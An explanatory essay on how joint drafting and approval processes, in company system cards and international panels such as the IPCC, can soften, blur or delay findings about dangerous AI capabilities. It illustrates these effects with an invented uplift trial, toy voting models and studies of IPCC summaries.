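# How joint drafting and sign-off hedge and delay findings about dangerous AI capabilities

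## What hedging, blurring and delay mean in a jointly written finding

Most of what the public learns about dangerous AI capabilities comes from documents that no single person controls. International panels of scientists write some of them, committees of appointed experts write others, and AI companies publish their own test results when they release a model. Many people work on each document before it is published, and at several points someone can ask for a different word, a further qualification or more time. Some of these requests correct mistakes, but others leave the reader with a weaker or vaguer warning than the evidence justified, or with the right warning too late to use. Telling them apart requires a few definitions, which are easiest to explain with an invented case.

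### One result, four sentences

Suppose a company wants to know whether its newest model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It recruits 120 people who have a biology degree but have never handled viruses, and randomly assigns them to two groups of 60. Everyone has a week to write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Both groups may use the internet, and the second may also use the model with its safeguards switched off. Experts who do not know who had the model then grade the plans. They pass 9 from the first group (15%) and 27 from the second (45%). With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere between about 15 and 45 percentage points, but chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. No participant did any laboratory work. A colleague separately asks each member of the test team how likely the model is to give a novice real help toward a weapon, and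 their answers centre on 70%.

Here are four sentences that the company could publish:

- Plain: "With the model 45% of novices wrote a workable plan, against 15% without it, and we think it about 70% likely that the model would help a novice toward a weapon, though we have not tested laboratory work."
- Softened: "The model gave novices a modest improvement on a planning exercise and is unlikely to help them toward a weapon."
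- Blurred: "The model may offer some help to some users under certain conditions."
- Deferred: "We will report on biological capabilities when further evaluation is complete."

The finding is what the evidence supports, not the sentence that reports it, and it is the same in all four cases. Softening makes the published sentence claim less danger or less certainty than the finding supports. The comparison is with the finding, not the draft, so if an early draft had claimed that the model "enables novices to build weapons", cutting it back to the plain sentence would have been a correction. Blurring lets one sentence be read in several ways, so that no outcome could show it wrong. Delay is the time between having enough evidence for a judgement and publishing that judgement. The company may have good reason to wait for a laboratory trial before it says anything about laboratory work, but it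 already has the result on written plans, so the delay in publishing that result has begun.

A finding can miss a warning, by failing to report a real danger, or raise a false alarm, by reporting a danger that does not exist. If a later trial shows that novices can carry out their plans, the softened sentence was a missed warning, and the deferred one was a missed warning for as long as it went unreported. If the trial shows that they cannot, a company that had announced that its model could build weapons would have raised a false alarm. The blurred sentence fits either result. Reporting danger more often easily reduces missed warnings, so a change in how people write these documents is an improvement only if it does not simply trade one error for the other.

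### Hedges that carry information

The plain sentence contains two useful hedges. "About 70% likely" lets a reader weigh the danger against the downsides of acting on it. With many such statements, somebody can also check the company's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the stated things happen. "We have not tested laboratory work" tells the reader what is unknown, and therefore which experiment would change the assessment. The word "may" gives the reader neither a probability nor a specific unknown, and it is compatible with both a 2% chance and a 90% chance. As a rough test, a hedge carries no information if nothing anyone could observe would count against the sentence.

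Writers can add empty hedges without acting in bad faith. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a 2016 article drawing on one author's experience of writing for the UN climate panel, suggests that scientists may avoid clear statements because of critical comments during the long editing process.

"Cannot rule out" falls in between. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest danger level on its scale for cyberattacks. It explained what that level means, for instance finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It had reached the conclusion only the night before, after a few days of test results, so there was hardly any delay. But it gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether it thought the chance was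 closer to 5% or 60%.

### The tests behind the sentence

The invented trial is a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes impressive skills from dangerous ones. A skill becomes dangerous when it weakens an obstacle that keeps a particular kind of person from causing a particular harm, so evaluators have to compare what that person can do with and without the model.

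Musheno cites two real studies that resemble the invented one. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a 153-person trial of the laboratory work itself, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed its several stages. The two results are compatible, but a drafting group that reports only one of them can inflate or soften the finding without stating anything false. The second result also doesn't show that the models had no effect, because a trial of that size could miss one.

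Developers judge such results against capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" biological threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training, measured against the tools available in 2021. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).) Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its threshold on whether a model can "significantly help" a similar group. Neither "meaningful" nor "significantly" comes with a number, so even before drafting begins, two honest people could look at 15% against 45% and disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

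Developers can fix such wording when somebody points it out. In February 2026 Anthropic described another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) revised the text to specify that it meant the pace of progress.

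Test results usually reach the public in a system card, which some developers call a model card or model report and which covers a model's tests, risks and safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that many of these documents leave out how the developer ran a test or how the result led to the conclusion. They propose a reporting standard under which developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements over what the results mean.

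A rule-out claim, a statement that a model lacks a capability or stays below a threshold, needs particular care because it can understate the danger even when nobody has edited it. If the invented trial had ended 15% against 17%, the company might have written that its model does not help novices. That would follow only if the testers had got the model's best performance, and they seldom know that they have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold was getting harder and rested on more subjective assessments than it would like.

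### Who writes, who objects and who decides

Sign-off is the approval that a person or body must give before a text appears. The arrangements differ a good deal.

In an intergovernmental assessment, scientists write a report that governments must approve. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments nominate most of its authors, the panel's elected leadership selects them, and both outside experts and governments comment on drafts. The IPCC (2013) tells authors in its rules of procedure to use calibrated language about uncertainty and to identify differing views that have significant support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, but they approve the short Summary for Policymakers (SPM) line by line and by consensus, with the authors in the room. Any government can therefore object to any sentence. The IPCC (2024) maintains in a fact sheet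 that this process makes statements "as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible". Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) are less sure, and in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* they list as one drawback that governments may shape what the summary emphasises or softens.

Appointed expert panels usually work without line-by-line approval by governments. A government, an academy or an international body sets the question and picks the members. The members write, reviewers may comment, and the panel or its chair settles the text under whatever rule it has for disagreement. Velasco and colleagues describe the UN committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, as an early international model that evaluates evidence and leaves safety standards to others. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established in 2025, has to report every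 year. Objections in such bodies come largely from fellow members, whose main leverage is that the panel wants their names on the text. Governments can still influence the result, since they may nominate the experts or pay for the work.

Companies draft and approve their own documents. At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Reports, periodic documents that overlap with its system cards. Other staff and usually some trusted outsiders comment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside testers contribute evidence, but they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time (Charnock,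 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Law has also begun to affect these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework that covers model reporting under Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

The company that signs off a system card also sells the model, so the card is not an agreement among independent experts, however able the scientists who ran the tests. A finding of dangerous capability can cost the company money. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needs robust safeguards before release, and at the "Critical" level the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. Companies may not always benefit from understatement, since a reputation for alarming power can also attract customers and investors. But the governments that approve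 a climate summary want different things and to some extent check one another, while the executives who approve a system card mostly share one employer and one launch date. Results from climate panels should therefore be applied to companies with caution.

### Four comparisons that can show softening

Nobody can observe a finding directly. To learn whether a process softened one, researchers have to set the published sentence beside something else.

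Where drafts are available, an earlier draft is the obvious text to compare a finding with. The IPCC posts its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, counted 886 revisions to one summary after it went to governments for review. Authors had made 598 of them, in full or in part, before the approval meeting opened, so a comparison that began with the meeting would have missed about two thirds of the revisions. Some revisions clarify the text rather than soften it. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, describe a comment in which the United States asked why solar and wind power had different market shares at similar capacity, and the authors rewrote a caption to explain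 the difference.

A more serious problem is that the draft may already reflect the objections its authors expect. Crippa and Bayer openly treat the draft as a "credible approximation" of the science. Yet *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea of a carbon budget entered an IPCC report, recounts that the chapter's authors had learned from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea. They prepared their text accordingly, and seem to have made their sentences easier to defend. Other authors might drop such sentences, and comparing drafts would not show that anything was missing.

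A researcher can compare the summary with the underlying report without needing drafts. This works for system cards too, since a reader can compare the headline conclusion with the test results further down. The comparison cannot show softening that affects both texts, and it cannot easily separate softening from the selection that any summary requires. The IPCC's rules also allow authors to change the chapters after acceptance so that they agree with the approved summary, so a researcher has to use the chapters as they stood before those changes.

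The authors' private beliefs would be more revealing. In the invented case, comparing the published "may" with a private estimate of 70% shows how much was lost. Researchers can ask authors afterwards, or an organiser can use structured elicitation, which collects each expert's judgement separately, usually as a number, and then combines them by a stated rule. Evidence of this sort is scarce. Crippa and Bayer surveyed 225 IPCC authors and found that only 10% regarded the summaries as purely scientific documents, but that general opinion doesn't show how an author's belief about a particular finding compares with the published sentence. Private judgements can also be wrong, so a gap between them and the text shows that the process changed the message, but not whether the change made it less accurate.

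Only the later outcome is evidence of whether a finding was true. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, a 2018 article, recalls an inaccurate prediction in the IPCC's 2007 report that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years. Critics could identify this as a false alarm because the prediction was specific, and they could not have shown a blurred version to be wrong. But outcomes are limited as evidence. They arrive late, a single event cannot show that "70% likely" was a bad estimate, and they do not reveal who weakened a sentence or at what stage. Warnings can also change what happens. If a company reports that its model could help a novice make a weapon and then adds safeguards that work, no attack follows, and from the outside the record looks the same as after a false alarm.

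## Why more signatures weaken, blur and slow a text

A group can soften, blur or delay a finding even if all its members are honest and know the subject, as long as they disagree a little and each can block the text. Some toy calculations illustrate this. They leave out most of what happens in real drafting, so the exact figures matter less than how they change as the group grows.

### The most cautious signatory sets the strength

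A warning's strength can range from 0, which tells the reader nothing, to 1, the most alarming wording anyone has proposed. Each of n signatories will accept any wording up to some limit. If everyone must agree, the group can publish nothing stronger than its most cautious member accepts, which is the lowest of the n limits. If the limits are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the chance that all of them are above a level x is (1 − x)ⁿ. Integrating this chance from 0 to 1 shows that the strongest warning the group can publish has an average strength of 1/(n + 1).

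The table shows the result for a small team, a large expert panel and a body of 195 governments, the size of the IPCC.

| Signatories | Unanimity | Two-thirds rule | Majority | Unanimity, limits between 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.024 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.605 |
| 195 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.601 |

Under a two-thirds or majority rule, the group can overrule its most cautious members, so adding signatories hardly changes the strength of the text. In the last column, the signatories largely agree to begin with. Unanimity still selects the lowest limit, but that limit is not very low, and going from 5 signatories to 195 lowers the strength by only 0.03. Similarly, 195 governments that form blocs behind five positions weaken the text about as much as five signatories would. The weakening therefore depends on the number of independent opinions and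 how far apart they are.

Even if holdouts are rare, a larger group is more likely to include one. If each signatory has a 1% chance of refusing any warning at all, the chance that at least one refuses is 5% in a group of five, 33% in a group of 40 and 86% in a group of 195.

The lowest limit can be the most accurate one. If a test was badly flawed and the finding supports only 0.1, a majority text at 0.5 is a false alarm and the unanimous text is closer to the truth. Unanimity reduces false alarms but increases missed warnings. The effect is reversed for a rule-out claim. When everyone has to sign a statement that an AI model is safe, the most worried signatory limits the reassurance. If any member could add a warning alone, the boldest would set its strength, which would average n/(n + 1) for n people, or 0.83 for five and 0.98 for forty. The effect of requiring more signatures therefore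 depends on which sentence needs them and what the public hears if the group fails to agree.

Scholars of international negotiation call this pattern the "law of the least ambitious program", Arild Underdal's idea that the least enthusiastic party limits what states do together. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) argue in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that it applies only under particular conditions. For example, it presupposes unanimity, but several international bodies decide by some form of majority. The toy calculation also fixes everyone's limit in advance, whereas real drafters persuade one another and may trade a strong sentence on one page for a weak one on another.

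### Vetoes from both sides

Some signers will refuse a sentence because it is too weak, a case not considered so far. A group may then find no clear sentence that all its members accept.

In the same invented bioweapons trial, five people must sign the sentence about how likely the AI model is to help a novice toward a weapon. Privately they put the chance at 35%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and each will sign any figure within 25 points of their own. The least worried refuses anything above 60% and the most worried anything below 65%, so they cannot agree on a figure, although four of the five would sign 70%. Somebody then suggests "The model may provide meaningful help to novices." The least worried takes "may" to mean about one chance in three, the most worried takes it as a cautious way of writing "very probably", and all five sign. Nobody has lied, but the sentence is too blurred for a reader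 to recover any of the five estimates from it.

The other four could have agreed on a figure between 55% and 60% if the person with the highest estimate had been absent, or between 65% and 85% if the person with the lowest had been. Larger groups are more likely to include two people whose estimates are too far apart for them to agree. If private estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and everyone has the same 25-point tolerance, two people can find a common figure 75% of the time, five people 19% of the time, ten people 1% of the time and forty people almost never.

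The five could instead publish their average, 67% (though averages of expert probabilities tend to be too cautious), or list all five numbers. Either way, they would have to give up the idea that everyone endorses the whole text.

If everyone with a veto dislikes alarming language, the text should come out weak but clear. A text that has to satisfy both alarmed and sceptical signatories is more likely to be vague or to omit the subject. On that reasoning, weak wording is the greater worry in a system card approved by a few executives with similar interests, and vague wording is the greater worry in an international report.

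### Waiting for the last reviewer

Suppose that each reviewer takes a week on average and that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so the expected wait for anyone who has not yet replied is always another week. If all n reviewers work in parallel, the first reply arrives after an average of 1/n weeks, the second after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last, which takes another full week. The average total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n weeks, or about 2.3 weeks for 5 reviewers, 4.3 for 40 and 5.9 for 195. If they review one after another, the average totals are 5, 40 and 195 weeks (nearly four years).

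Parallel review therefore adds little delay, even for a very large group, but only if no objection sends the text back to everyone else. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of demanding a change that all the others must then approve in a new round, five reviewers need 2.4 weeks on average and forty need 6.4. A group of 195 needs about 42 weeks, because only one round in seven goes through without an objection. Bringing all the governments into one room, as the IPCC does, avoids most of these restarts. A deadline also helps, because two weeks is long enough for 86% of the reviews whatever the size of the group, and most of the remaining wait is for a few stragglers.

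Despite these drawbacks, reviewers are useful because they find mistakes. If each reader has a 20% chance of noticing a particular error, five readers will all miss it 33% of the time and twenty readers only 1% of the time. Beyond that, more readers will catch little else, while each additional veto continues to weaken and slow the text. Reviewers can also point out mistakes without having a veto.

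### Committees that want to look competent

The calculations above assume that signatories care only about the wording, but experts also care about their reputations. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models the effects of that concern. In the simplest version, two experts decide whether to approve a risky project. Each receives a private hint about whether it will succeed. A competent expert's hint is always right and an incompetent expert's is no better than a coin toss, but neither expert knows whether they are competent. They compare hints and vote, and outsiders then judge them without ever learning whether the project was a good idea.

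Two competent experts always receive the same hint, so if two experts openly disagree, at least one must be incompetent. If outsiders initially give each expert a two-thirds chance of being competent, they should raise it to 77% when they learn that the two agreed and cut it to 40% when they learn that the two disagreed. The cut applies equally to the expert who was right and the one who was wrong, so both gain by hiding the disagreement. Visser and Swank show that the same holds for larger committees.

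Their second, less intuitive result is that experts who care enough about their reputations will sometimes approve the project when their hints conflict. The project loses money on average, so the pair should approve it only if both hints are good. Outsiders know this and take approval as a sign that the experts agreed. If announcing a danger is the unusual step that requires agreement, concern for reputation would push a committee toward false alarms rather than silence.

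Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested the theory in a laboratory with 282 participants, mostly students. Pairs received coloured balls as hints and decided whether to approve a project, while other participants rated how likely each member was to have had good information. In two of the experiment's four versions, members earned more if their ratings were higher. In one of these and one of the others, members could also tell the raters how confident they were. Raters saw "very confident" 71% of the time when pay depended on ratings and 28% when it did not, while expressions of doubt fell from 8% to 3% when pay was at stake. Members misreported their hints to each other less than 1% of the time, so the doubt disappeared between the private conversation and the public statement. The theory's second prediction failed, however, since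 pairs approved projects on divided evidence about equally often whether or not their reputations were at stake.

This makes a text sound more certain than the evidence allows, so it is not softening, but the two can occur together. A committee may weaken a sentence through bargaining and then present it with great confidence.

How well the theory applies to real drafting depends mainly on two assumptions: that competent people always see the same thing, and that members want above all to look competent. Competent evaluators can disagree when a threshold is vague, and outsiders who understand this have less reason to think badly of those who do. Visser and Swank acknowledge that an academic adviser may prefer to look independent, and that a delegate may need to show colleagues at home that they voted as instructed. Employees of a single company probably have fewer such reasons to dissent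 openly. Openness may not solve the problem either. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that a committee that must publish transcripts will arrange to talk privately beforehand.

### Signing because everyone else has

A unanimity rule can fail even at preventing false alarms, its usual justification. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show this in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), using a model in which each juror has some private evidence, nobody discusses it before the vote, and a conviction requires every vote. Feddersen explains how a doubtful juror reasons in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007). The juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others have voted to convict. If they have, their combined evidence probably outweighs the juror's own, so the juror should vote to convict too. But the others may be reasoning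 the same way, in which case their votes may not reflect their own evidence.

Suppose five specialists have each run a different test of an AI model, and each test gives the right answer 80% of the time. Suppose also that the model is as likely to be dangerous as not, and that a false alarm is as bad as a missed danger. A warning goes out only if enough of the specialists sign it.

| Rule and behaviour | False alarm, if there is no danger | Missed warning, if there is |
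|---|---|---|
| Majority of five, each following their own test | 6% | 6% |
| All five, each following their own test | 0.03% | 67% |
| All five, each reasoning like the doubtful juror | 11% | 37% |
| All forty, each reasoning like the doubtful juror | 15% | 37% |

In the third row, a specialist whose test found nothing still signs 56% of the time. At that rate, the evidence implied by four other signatures exactly balances the specialist's own doubt, so no specialist can do better by behaving differently. Both kinds of error are more common than under majority rule. With forty specialists, false alarms become even more frequent, while a majority vote would almost never be wrong.

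The model's most important assumption is that jurors do not talk to each other. Feddersen cautions that the model is abstract and no argument for abolishing unanimous verdicts, and notes that the voting rule would not matter if jurors shared all their information first. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) finds that if jurors can communicate to a limited extent, or if a split jury leads to a mistrial, there are general conditions under which it makes sense for everyone to vote sincerely, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. It is less clear whether people who want different outcomes will share what they know. Coughlan found that full sharing fails in the classical model, but *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) finds that it is possible in a wide range of cases when the jurors' information is described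 differently.

Drafters talk for months and can change the wording, whereas a jury can only convict or acquit. The problem is therefore more likely to arise at the end, when a dozen busy people separately approve a finished document and each assumes that the others have checked it.

### Should experts speak with one voice?

Philosophers have asked whether a divided group should present a united position at all. Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how a committee of scientists, which had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation, weighed reaching consensus against accurately reporting how much its members disagreed. The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes two of the motives Beatty considers for hiding a dispute. One is paternalistic, because it assumes that the public benefits from a single message, as children supposedly do when their parents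 privately settle disagreements about child-rearing. The other is that experts want to protect their status as experts.

Readers may misunderstand a joint text. Beatty notes in *Consensus* that at the IPCC the word means less that everyone agrees than that nobody openly objects, which leaves much unsaid about what members think. On the scale from 0 to 1, a group whose five limits are all 0.2 publishes the same sentence as a group with one limit at 0.2 and four at 0.9. A government deciding on safeguards would surely want to know which group wrote it.

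Unanimity can even be weaker evidence than a divided vote. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a Talmudic rule under which a court that convicted unanimously had to acquit the accused. If somebody may have dictated the verdict, a lone dissent suggests that the judges were free to disagree. Suppose again that there are five judges, each right 80% of the time. Once the chance of a dictated verdict exceeds about half a percent, a four-to-one vote to convict is better evidence of guilt than a unanimous one. In a company, the pressure would more often be toward reassurance, so a unanimous statement that a model is safe would deserve less weight.

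Groups can have reasons beyond vanity or paternalism to speak with one voice. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, credits Beatty and Moore (2010) with the idea that consensus can be a sign of successful reasoning, and cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy. If people treat any disagreement as a reason to do nothing, a group that reports its disputes candidly may leave them less prepared for a danger that most of its members consider real. Dang still thinks that consensus reports lose too much. They tend to say only what every member can accept, large groups have to simplify more of their evidence to reach agreement, and readers cannot see the reasoning behind the result. Dang proposes that groups without a consensus publish a minority report beside the majority's.

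The disagreement depends largely on how readers respond to dissent, and assuming that officials choosing safeguards respond as voters do is risky. Allowing dissent may also change little by itself. Between 1977 and 2013, the US National Institutes of Health ran expert panels on disputed medical questions, and the panels could report minority opinions alongside the majority's. According to Dang, only three of their more than 160 reports included a minority report. Either genuine agreement or a wish to look competent would explain that record.

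## What government approval changes in IPCC summaries

Researchers have counted the changes to the wording of IPCC summaries and found that government approval lengthens most of them. One large comparison also finds that the summaries lean toward the alarming end of the evidence, whereas the toy calculations predict that a text needing the agreement of 195 governments will be weak, vague or late. The clearest losses are passages about who or what is responsible.

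### From outline to approved sentence

Governments influence an IPCC report before anyone writes it. They decide whether and when to produce one. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timeline for the next set of reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Governments also approve an outline of chapter titles and topics. De Pryck, who observed the panel's meetings between 2014 and 2022, describes in *Governmental Approval* how some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" even at that stage.

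The authors then write on their own and submit drafts to three rounds of review. Outside experts comment first. An older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally allowed them eight weeks, and never less than six. Experts and governments comment on the next draft, and only governments comment on the draft Summary for Policymakers. According to De Pryck, some authors respond to hostile comments by censoring themselves, while others keep the disputed sentence and prepare to defend it.

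Finally, delegates and authors meet for about a week to review the summary line by line. Delegates ask for changes when they find a sentence unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced, irrelevant or "policy-prescriptive", meaning that it tells governments what to do. The authors reply from a podium with wording they can support. If a dispute continues, the chair sends the parties to a "huddle" at the back of the room or to a formal contact group, led jointly by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The text is accepted once nobody asks to speak.

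A small group of the 195 governments dominates most discussions, and influence also depends on being able to last until the end of the meeting. The March 2023 meeting on the synthesis of the sixth assessment finished two days late, after many delegates from developing countries had gone home, according to *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023), an account by IISD, a think tank that covers UN environmental talks.

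Authors are well placed to keep false sentences out of the summary. The summary must be consistent with the underlying report, and De Pryck notes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it accepted a change without the authors' consent. Authors also choose the qualifiers that express their confidence. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" label in 2023 and India pressed for a deletion, the chair replied that qualifiers were the authors' responsibility. The sentence stayed in with one term changed.

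IPCC authors have less protection against omissions. If governments agree to delete a true sentence, the authors can only plead, bargain or threaten to leave. They threatened to resign in 2014, when a paragraph on climate justice was close to being cut from that year's synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalls that this made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

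A single government, however, does not have a full veto, because the rules allow the summary to record a dissenting view, for example in a footnote. Few governments want the summary to name them as dissenters, so objectors usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. A lone objector therefore often has to choose between accepting a sentence and dissenting publicly, which makes IPCC consensus less demanding than the unanimity in the toy calculations.

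### Longer summaries, mostly revised before the meeting

Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received with the approved texts for all eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, which the IPCC completed in 2007 and 2014. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. The average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth. Real delegates can satisfy everyone by adding a sentence for each party as well as by weakening the text, which was the only option in the toy model.

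Authors did most of the revising of the 2014 summary on climate impacts before the approval meeting. Mach and colleagues also classified each revision by one or two purposes. Clarity, scientific rigour and explanation made up half of the purposes before the meeting. During the meeting, larger shares went to policy relevance (15%, up from 6%), wider coverage of examples (15%, up from 8%), and emphasis and balance (17%, up from 12%). The degree of qualification, the category closest to hedging, made up 5% of purposes before the meeting and 6% during it. These percentages do not measure whether the qualifications became stronger or weaker.

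Insiders classified the changes. According to Carnegie Science, Christopher Field, who wrote the study with three others, co-chaired the working group responsible for that summary. The team relied on its own memory of why each change had been necessary. An outsider could not have recovered many of those reasons, but people who helped negotiate a sentence may remember a change as a clarification when a critic would call it softening.

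Totals also hide large differences between passages. The table gives word counts for some of the politically sensitive ones in the fifth assessment.

| Passage | Government draft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming (physical science, 2013) | 132 | 217 |
| The "hiatus", an apparent slowdown in warming (physical science, 2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions (physical science, 2013) | 145 | 275 |
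| Global economic losses and other economic impacts (impacts, 2014) | 113 | 259 |
| Box on the UN climate treaty's goal of avoiding dangerous interference (impacts, 2014) | 445 | 593 |
| Box on the same goal (synthesis, 2014) | 156 | 0 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions (mitigation, 2014) | 677 | 233 |

Added length doesn't show whether a finding became stronger or weaker, since extra words about a slowdown in warming could either explain it away or give it more weight. Deletions are easier to interpret. The mitigation summary lost about two thirds of its section on international cooperation, along with three figures and ten figure panels that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. Governments and authors deleted the most, relative to what they added, from this summary and one other, and earlier accounts describe both approval meetings as unusually tense. Mach and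 colleagues acknowledge that such cuts may have distorted the summaries.

Half the summaries also became easier to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The formula cannot detect blurring, because it counts a hedge such as "may" only as a short word.

### Whose comments change the text

The best evidence on the written comments comes from Crippa and Bayer, who studied the 2022 summary on mitigation. Governments sent 4,954 comments on a draft of about 40 pages. Crippa and Bayer excluded the European Union's comments, purely editorial comments, and comments that raised several points or referred to several passages, which left 3,646. The United States sent the most, with 540, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Saudi Arabia sent 202.

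Research assistants compared the draft before and after the comments. They counted a comment as incorporated if the authors had changed anything to address it, "in language or in spirit". The authors incorporated 31% of the comments, and 8% led them to delete something. This broad definition avoids arguments about how large a change has to be, but it counts a clearer caption the same as a weaker conclusion.

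The 31% figure for incorporated comments therefore does not measure softening. Crippa and Bayer print ten comments as examples, and these point in several directions. The IPCC authors deleted the word "potential" at India's request, which in many sentences would make a claim firmer. At Britain's request, they replaced a vague phrase with explicit mention of carbon trading and carbon pricing. Saudi Arabia objected to a projection that warming would reach a median of 2.4°C to 3.5°C by 2100 without stronger policies, calling the language prescriptive, but the authors left it unchanged. Argentina asked for "low carbon options" instead of "plant-based diets", without success at that stage. Ten comments are too few to show the overall direction.

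Governments' comments succeeded more often when academics from the same country were on the team responsible for the passage. Each extra percentage point in those academics' share of the team raised a comment's chance of success by about 0.7 points. In one passage on energy demand, British academics made up 12% of the team, which raised the chance for a British comment by about 9 points. The predicted chance was 43% with no academics from the commenting government's country and 63% at the upper end, where they made up roughly a third of the team. The chance of a deletion rose from 4% to 8%, though the statistical evidence for that increase is weaker.

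These estimates account for some countries writing better comments in general and some passages attracting more changes. They do not fully rule out that authors accepted their home governments' comments because those comments were better. A country with many solar researchers, for example, may supply both the scientists who write the solar passages and the officials best able to comment on them. Crippa and Bayer controlled for the length, readability and technicality of comments, but none of these measures whether a comment was right. They think it more likely that academics accommodate their home governments because those governments influence appointments and research funding. Authors who worked for ministries or companies showed no clear bias toward their home governments, which is evidence against governments giving authors direct orders.

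A survey experiment did not reproduce the effect. Crippa and Bayer showed 167 former IPCC authors six invented sentences, each with a government comment, and randomly varied whether the comment came from the author's own country. Authors were about 5 percentage points less likely to change the text for their own government, a difference that chance could explain. Crippa and Bayer say they would have needed about 400 people to detect an effect of that size. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a 20-point advantage for home governments. They suggest that IPCC authors normally decide in teams and can cite the full report, while a person answering a survey alone may fear looking partisan. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data. The only significant result, a penalty of nearly 20 points for home governments among authors outside universities and research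 institutes, is based on 19 people.

All six invented comments in the experiment asked authors to qualify or soften the text, for example by changing "high confidence" to "medium-to-high confidence" or adding a clause about the complexity of attributing impacts to climate change. When the comment came from a foreign government, authors said they would change the text 54% of the time. They had no report to check, and agreeing to a change did not commit them to the proposed wording. Still, the result suggests that many authors consider a request for more caution reasonable even when no one is pressing them.

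### Three disputes over wording

Counting comments leaves out the arguments in the meeting itself, and three well-known disputes show how differently those can end.

In 1995, delegates from major oil-exporting countries objected to a draft that called the human influence on the climate "appreciable". After two days of debate the meeting settled on "discernible", according to the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose account appears in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. An appreciable influence is large enough to matter, whereas a discernible one need only be large enough to detect. The approved sentence therefore claimed less, but it was not necessarily vaguer, because scientists can test whether an influence is detectable. It was softened in the strict sense only if the evidence in 1995 supported "appreciable", which one scientist's recollection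 cannot establish.

The authors had a better outcome with the carbon budget in 2013. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a maximum total, which raises the question of who may emit the rest. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the opponents, and *Changing climate change* reports that the passage was the last that the meeting approved. Critics complained that one figure ignored gases other than carbon dioxide, a fair scientific point that also served their interests. The passage survived. The dispute's main effects were to delay it and, as the table shows, nearly double its length. No one has shown that the conclusion itself became weaker.

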